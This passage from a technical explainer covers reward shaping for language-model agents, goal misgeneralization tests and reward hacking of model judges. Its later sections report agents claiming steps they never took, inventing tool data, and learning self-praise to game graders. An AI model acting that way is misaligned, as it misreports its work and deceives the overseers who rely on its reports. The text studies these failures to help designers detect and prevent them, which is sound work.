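A mismatched discount makes things worse because it can penalize progress. GRPO usually adds up a run's rewards without discounting them. If the designer computes F with γ = 0.99, run D totals −0.012 and an idle run totals 0. In a group with two of each, dividing by σ gives the idle runs an advantage of +1 and the runs that made progress −1. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, state that γ in the formula has to match the discount of the learning method. For GRPO that means γ = 1,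 which gives both D and the idle run a total of 0.

The size of the potential matters too. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps it below 0.9 when reaching the goal earns 1. The reward for the final step is the goal reward minus the potential of the state before it, so this limit keeps that reward above 0.1. In the address task with Φ = k/5, run A's final step earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If Φ were k, the step would earn 1 − 4 = −3. Finishing would still be the best policy in the long run, since the potential is also subtracted if the agent stops anywhere else, but an agent early in its training might learn to put off a step that earns −3.

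### A potential that follows one route

The potential Φ = k/5 comes from the recording, so it favours the annotated route just as the milestone list does, but it doesn't change the best policy. Under this shaping, run C still totals 1, and run A, which takes five steps, totals 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. By the end of the run, A has lost whatever it earned for opening pages. The proof doesn't assume that Φ is sensible, so it holds even if the potential comes from a bad recording.

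The guarantee covers the policy an agent would reach with unlimited learning, but real training is limited. Opening the orders page earns 0.198 at once, while trying the command and mistyping the order number earns nothing. An agent that has never succeeded with the command therefore has an incentive only to open the page. After it learns run A, switching to run C would raise its reward only from 0.96 to 1.

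*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that, for agents that estimate the value of each action, learning with potential-based rewards is exactly the same as learning without them from estimates that start at the potential. The shaping therefore works as a first guess about which states are good. Enough experience corrects a bad guess, but until then the agent follows it. A language model trained with GRPO keeps no such estimates, so the equivalence doesn't carry over directly, though the pull towards the early rewards should be similar.

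Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko measured how long a bad guess can affect an agent. Their agent moves through a maze, collects flags and leaves through an exit, where it earns 100 for each flag. The potential is the agent's current step in a plan made by a planning program, multiplied by a scale factor. The factor is set so that the potential at the end of the plan equals the greatest reward available. If the agent leaves the plan, it keeps the potential of the last planned state it visited, so it isn't penalized for exploring.

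The researchers then changed the plan to include flags that did not exist in the maze. Over ten runs of 50,000 attempts each, the agent performed worse on average than one with a correct plan. Its performance stopped changing after about 5,000 attempts, so it had settled into a worse policy rather than just learning slowly. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that a given agent will find it.

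In an earlier abstract, *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013) report the same outcome for a plan that left out flags the agent should have collected. Such a plan resembles a recording that omits the identity check. The invented flags are a harsher test than the habits in the address task, because the agent could never collect them, whereas an agent that filters the list unnecessarily can still finish.

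The researchers' solution was to let the agent correct the plan. It tracks how often it collects each listed flag. If the ratio of successes to failures for a flag falls below 0.3, the agent searches the room where the flag should be. If it finds nothing, the program deletes the flag and computes a new plan. Within a few hundred attempts, this agent did as well as one with a correct plan. For a milestone list, the equivalent would be to look for milestones that successful runs keep missing, which is the audit described earlier.

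A designer can also avoid a route-specific potential from the start. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a state is the reward the best policy would still earn from there. In a maze where the agent has to collect flags in order, Ng and colleagues approximated this with the share of flags still to collect and a rough estimate of the total steps. The exact distance to the goal, described in the section on landmarks, would serve the same purpose and doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state.

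### Potentials scored by a language model

For most office software, nobody can compute that distance, but a model can guess it. Müller and Kudenko give a small vision-language model pairs of images from a simulated robot and ask which image shows it closer to the goal. They train a scoring model on the answers and use its score as the potential. Wrong answers can slow learning but don't change which policy is best, so they can use a small model that makes mistakes. In their experiments, the robots still learned faster than without the shaping.

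In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) extend the idea to agents that follow a plan. A language model writes a list of subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one, and this score is the potential. They argue that the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are, and confirm it on a task with three states and four possible policies.

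The argument has a gap when the subgoal changes. Their formula is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

where g is the current subgoal. Suppose g is "open order 1042" and the agent opens the order, so the score for g reaches 1. The next subgoal is "save the new address", with a score of 0. The agent has received γ × 1 for its progress on the first subgoal, and the next step subtracts the score for the second, which is 0. The earlier payment never cancels. Each completed subgoal leaves a bonus behind, so the reward is again an ordinary milestone reward, which can change the best policy. The numerical test does not involve a change of subgoal, so it could not reveal this. Writing the first term as γΦ(s′, g′), with g′ as the new subgoal, restores the cancellation, because the potential then belongs to the combined state of the environment and the plan.

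The same test also omits the condition that final states have zero potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere else, shaping should lower the value of the best policy by 1, from 0.9 to −0.1. Hounwanou and colleagues report 0.71 because they never set the final state's potential to zero. That potential, discounted twice, adds 0.81. The best policy happened to stay the same in that small example.

A reliable guarantee is needed because model-written plans can include many unnecessary subgoals. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter model write plans for 20 grid-world tasks. On average, the plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals that people had listed, and 5.3 of the plans' 8 subgoals matched none of those. Some of the 5.3 may be valid steps worded differently, since the comparison only counted shared words. But if even half are unnecessary, rewarding each completed subgoal would teach the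 agent many steps that the task does not need.

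## Testing whether a trained agent learned the goal or the annotated steps

Suppose a trained agent succeeds at 95% of its order-system tasks. It may have learned to get the right address onto the right order by whatever means are available, or it may have learned to open the orders page, filter the list, open an order, type, press save and press notify. In the system used for training, both agents produce run A and earn the same reward, so their scores on the training tasks can't distinguish them. An agent that types the new address but never presses save fails the outcome check, but one that copies all the steps passes every check until something in the system changes.

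### Agents that kept their skills and missed the goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal.

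An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Any test on changed tasks needs a baseline like this, because without one the standard agent's score would look like a partial grasp of the goal.

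Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is closer to a milestone list. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The agent learned to overvalue an intermediate step that had never earned a reward, so agents are likely to overvalue a rewarded step even more.

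*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, an expert partner visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order. The agent kept following the new partner, although it could see its reward becoming more and more negative.

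Another of their examples involves Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic, and in each one the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns before answering. Given a sum with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right questions. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?". The instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values, but every example contained a question, and the model copied that step.

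### Five tests

These failures appeared when the researchers changed something that had been constant in training. A designer can make such changes on purpose in several ways.

| Test | In the address task | An agent that learned the goal | An agent that learned the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the annotated route and leave another open | The customer filter stops working, but the search box and command tool still work | Finds the order another way | Keeps trying the filter, gives up or reports success |
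| Rename or move elements | "Save" becomes "Apply" and moves to the top of the form | Reads the new label and presses it | Clicks where "Save" used to be |
| Offer a shorter route | A new button edits the address from the list | Often uses the button | Opens the order as before |
| Start off the route | The address is already saved, and only the notice is missing | Sends the notice | Filters the list and saves the address again |
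| Remove the milestone reward and continue training | Only success pays | Keeps succeeding and may drop the filter step | Keeps the same steps, or never finishes if it had been living on checkpoints |

The blocked-route test is the most direct, but each task must still be possible with the route blocked, so a person or another agent should complete it that way first. The renaming test also needs a control. If an untrained model does as well with the new labels as with the old ones, the new labels haven't made the task harder, and any drop in the trained agent's performance comes from its training.

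The shorter route gives useful evidence only when the agent takes it. An agent that has learned the goal may still stick to a route that has worked reliably, especially if the reward doesn't favour shorter runs.

Of the five tests, removing the milestone reward is the weakest at catching a copier that finishes its tasks. That agent still earns the full reward for success, so it has no incentive to change. Continued training is more informative on blocked tasks, because it shows how quickly each agent recovers. An agent that recovers after a few updates already had most of the skills it needed.

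### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A designer trains two agents from the same model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for success and giving the other added credit for m1 to m5. Each agent then attempts 400 intact tasks and 400 tasks in which the customer filter doesn't work.

| Agent | Intact tasks | Blocked tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
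| Outcome and milestone rewards | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The milestone agent looks slightly better on the intact tasks and is 10 points worse on the blocked ones. The standard error of a gap between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n runs each, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If two agents succeed on 70% and 60% of 400 runs each, the standard error of the gap is about 3.4 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from 3.4 to 16.6 points. With 50 runs each, the interval would run from about −9 to 29 points, and the designer couldn't rule out that the agents were equally good.

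To plan the test, the designer can turn the formula around. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 95% level, each agent needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. This gives about 350 runs per agent for 70% against 60%, and about 1,370 for 70% against 65%. The difference between the two drops (12 points) is noisier because it combines four success rates. With 400 runs in each cell, its interval runs from about 4 to 20 points.

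Repeated attempts at one task give the designer less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. If each agent makes m attempts at every task and results on the same task have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of runs is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so 400 runs give about as much information as 83 independent ones. Training is also random, and two agents trained with the same reward may differ by several points, so the designer should train several agents with each reward before attributing a difference to the milestones.

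A lower score on the blocked tasks doesn't show why the agent failed. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, which can be a change to the prompt, makes it do the task well. The designer can therefore repeat the failed runs with one sentence added to the prompt, such as "the search box also finds orders". If the agent now succeeds, it had the skill and didn't look for another route. If it still fails, it may never have learned to use the search box, perhaps because the milestone reward made it stop trying that route during training. The designer should also read some failed runs, because an agent that says it couldn't find the order is much safer than one that reports a change it never made.

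### Language-model agents in changed interfaces

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, ran the renaming test on agents trained on demonstrations. They renamed the available actions in 16 environments but kept accurate descriptions of what each action did and left the tasks unchanged. Models without this training mostly handled the new names, but the trained agents often didn't. In a simulated web shop, one trained agent's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms and to 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols.

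That agent was built on Llama 2, which is now very old, but newer models showed a milder version of the fault. In a set of virtual science experiments, training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 60.1 to 86.2. When the actions were renamed, the trained model averaged 63.3 and the untrained one 53.0. About three-fifths of the gain from training disappeared under the new names, and the rest carried over.

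In the failed runs, the agent seems to copy the annotated steps. In one, the shop had replaced the action "click" with "press". The agent kept sending "click", even though each response from the environment listed only "find" and "press" as valid actions.

Gu and colleagues also measured which name the agents preferred when both the old and new names worked. For each task they computed (old + 1) / (new + 1), where "old" and "new" are the numbers of times the agent used each name, and took the geometric mean over tasks. In the household simulation, untrained models had ratios close to 1, while two agents trained on demonstrations had ratios of 9.9 and 15.5. But in the web shop, the agents whose scores had dropped sharply under renaming had ratios of about 1. A ratio near 1 can mean that an agent uses both names equally or that it hardly uses either, so this measure can't replace the renaming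 test.

The ordinary score can also mislead a designer choosing when to stop training. On database tasks, Qwen3-8B's score under the original names rose early in training while its score under the new names fell, so stopping there would have produced the more brittle agent.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about places using tools. They trained one agent on demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and format, not steps. Both became nearly perfect in the original setting. They then made a tool return a notice that it was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. The demonstration-trained agent tended to treat the notice as a successful result, make up the data and continue, and its accuracy fell by about 45 points. The untrained model's accuracy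 fell by 8.5 points. The agent trained by reinforcement learning switched to the new tool.

Both agents did worse when a tool silently returned nothing and they had to try something else, and the problem grew with further training. The reinforcement-trained agent was quicker to adopt a new tool that replaced several old steps. But both did badly when the researchers reversed the dependency between two tools, often acting as if the old order still held even though the documentation described the new one. So an agent can learn a fixed sequence without any reward for following it.

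Milestone rewards lie between these two training methods, since the agent chooses its own actions but earns extra reward for choosing the annotated ones. Milestone-trained agents would probably be less brittle than Lv and colleagues' demonstration-trained ones and more brittle than the others, but neither study tested this.

Variety in training helps, as it did in CoinRun. When Lv and colleagues added renamed tools, error messages and impossible tasks to the demonstrations, the drop in score caused by the obsolete-tool reply shrank from 45.3 points to 5.3. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) pairs every training interface with a copy in which only the descriptions identify the right tool, and reports that this also makes agents trained on demonstrations robust to renamed actions.

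The same symptoms can come from an agent's memory instead of its training. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with experience using a tool failed most tasks after it changed without notice, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. A designer should clear any stored records of earlier runs before testing, or the test will also measure their effect.

### Agents that ignore a new plan

Another way to test whether an agent has learned particular steps is to tell it to follow different ones. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 runs by four models fixing software bugs under eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it and check the fix. When given no plan, Devstral-small still mostly followed that sequence. When told to fix the bug before reproducing it, the model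 still reproduced the bug first.

This could be blind habit, but reproducing a bug first is also good practice, and Liu and colleagues think the agents were replacing a poor instruction with a better one. Keeping the old order of steps when told to use a new one is good evidence of copying only if the old order has no advantage in the task.

Their data also include cases where writing a test, usually a good step, did harm. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, because it then skipped the test. With the standard plan, it wrote a faulty test and kept trying to make its fix pass that test. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models remembered some of these fixes from training, so these cases are weaker evidence against writing a test than they look.

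### When another route is still open

The experiment closest to the blocked-route test is in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which gave runs a bonus for differing from the other runs in their group. The designer first chooses what counts as a difference, such as which places the agent visits. The method bases each run's bonus on its average distance from the rest of the group and adds it to the run's advantage after rescaling.

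On ordinary tasks in the household simulation, the standard method succeeded 91.6% of the time, and four versions of this method succeeded 86.8% to 91.6% of the time. By that measure, the bonus made no difference or slightly hurt performance. The researchers then disrupted a set of tasks that had verified alternative solutions. Without further training, the agent trained for variety did 7.5 points better than the standard one. It also did 8.3 points better at completing tasks while obeying a user's restrictions on where it could go.

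Neither agent in this comparison had milestones from a recording, so the result shows the value of keeping several routes but not how much harm an annotated route does.

### Writing for the judge

When a language model judges whether a run has met a milestone, the agent can also claim steps it did not take. The database will show that the address was never saved, but a judge that reads the agent's messages may accept "I have updated the address" as proof. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term linguistic reward hacking for responses that satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but not its meaning. Among other checks, it suggests separately verifying the steps a model claims to have taken.

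In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) address this problem in coding agents. They reward each stage of the work and use a language model to judge the requirements that a program can't check. They warn that if a stage requires repeated attempts at a fix, an agent can meet this requirement by running the same test command several times. To detect such behavior, they use a program that looks for repeated commands and commands that do nothing, among other signs. The program can only take reward away, so the agent can't earn anything by passing its checks.

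They also keep the stage reward smaller than the outcome reward. In a successful run, a stage gets 1.5 if the checks accept it and 0.5 if they don't. But as with any small milestone reward, if every run in the group succeeds, a judge that rejects an unusual but valid stage can still train the agent to avoid it.

Most of the detailed evidence on gaming a model judge comes from written answers, not agent tasks. In that setting, a judge usually checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and training rewards the model for the share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they had three much stronger models recheck the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted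 as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% at the start to 65% by the end. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger training judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

Both judges made the same types of mistake. They accepted a requirement with several parts when only some were met (36% of cases), credited the model with something it hadn't stated (35%), or accepted something only loosely related (29%). Because of the first type, a milestone like "The agent has confirmed the customer's identity and read back the new address" is safer as two milestones.

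In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a weakness to a judge to study how models learn to exploit it. The reward was a normal judge's score plus 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the added feature in six of eight settings. The model rewarded for self-praise on health questions scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus. An agent that ends each run by claiming it did everything correctly is using self-praise in much the same way.

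On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words at about step 116, but a preference for self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise had appeared less often in good answers. This is a problem for milestones, because an agent that has just saved an address will usually say so. That statement accompanies success from the start, so the agent may learn to make it early.

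In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, omitting the same criteria for every answer in a group. Without this, a stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, answers from late in training consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The scores still fell from their peaks, but by less.

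The method could work for model-judged milestones, but it wouldn't fix a list that contains habits. Yang and colleagues show that random omissions change only the scale of the average advantage. If the list includes m2, filtering by customer, the agent still earns more on average for filtering, and run C still earns less.

### What to watch during training

The simplest warning sign is a milestone reward that rises while the success rate stays flat. The two measurements have to come from different sources, because if the same judge scores both the milestones and the result, both scores may rise while the work gets worse, as in the rubric experiments. The designer should regularly compare the milestone reward with a state check or a stronger judge. A short flat period may be a false alarm, as with the DoorKey warning rule, but it is worth investigating if success stays flat over several checks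 and most of the new reward goes to failed runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the same answer is without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four training runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or almost the end, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

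Another measure is the number of different routes among the successful runs, which requires a rule for when two runs count as the same route. Comparing every click would make almost every run unique. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reduces a coding agent's run to its phases, such as finding the code, changing it and testing it, and merges repeats of the same phase. For the address task, the phases could be how the agent found the order, saved the address and sent the notice.

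A plain count of routes is slow to react, because a route that the agent has almost abandoned still counts as one. A better measure is the effective number of routes,

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each route's share of the successful runs. In the simplified training model from the section on audits, N is about 1.6 after three rounds with milestone rewards, because route A has crowded out B and C. With a reward for success only, N is 3. The success rates are almost identical, so only N reveals the narrowing.

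A falling N doesn't prove that the milestones caused the drop, because agents can also lose variety without them. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyzes how reinforcement learning settles on a few correct solutions even when every correct solution earns the same reward. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed research ideas and was rewarded for their results, and 119 of 128 ideas sampled late in training were one of two common ideas. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that demonstrations can also reduce variety. Training on demonstrated moves in board games cut the variety of a model's play by more than its accuracy required, and training on several good moves for each position partly restored that variety.

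The designer therefore needs a second agent, trained on success alone, to show how much narrowing would have happened anyway. It also helps to compare both agents with the model before training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for question answering, counting the distinct answers that appear during training and in an equal number of samples from the original model. The sample sizes should match because more runs tend to produce more distinct routes.

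If N falls much faster with milestones than without them, the next step is the blocked-route test, because the agent may favor the annotated route only for being the best one and still be able to use the others when it is blocked.
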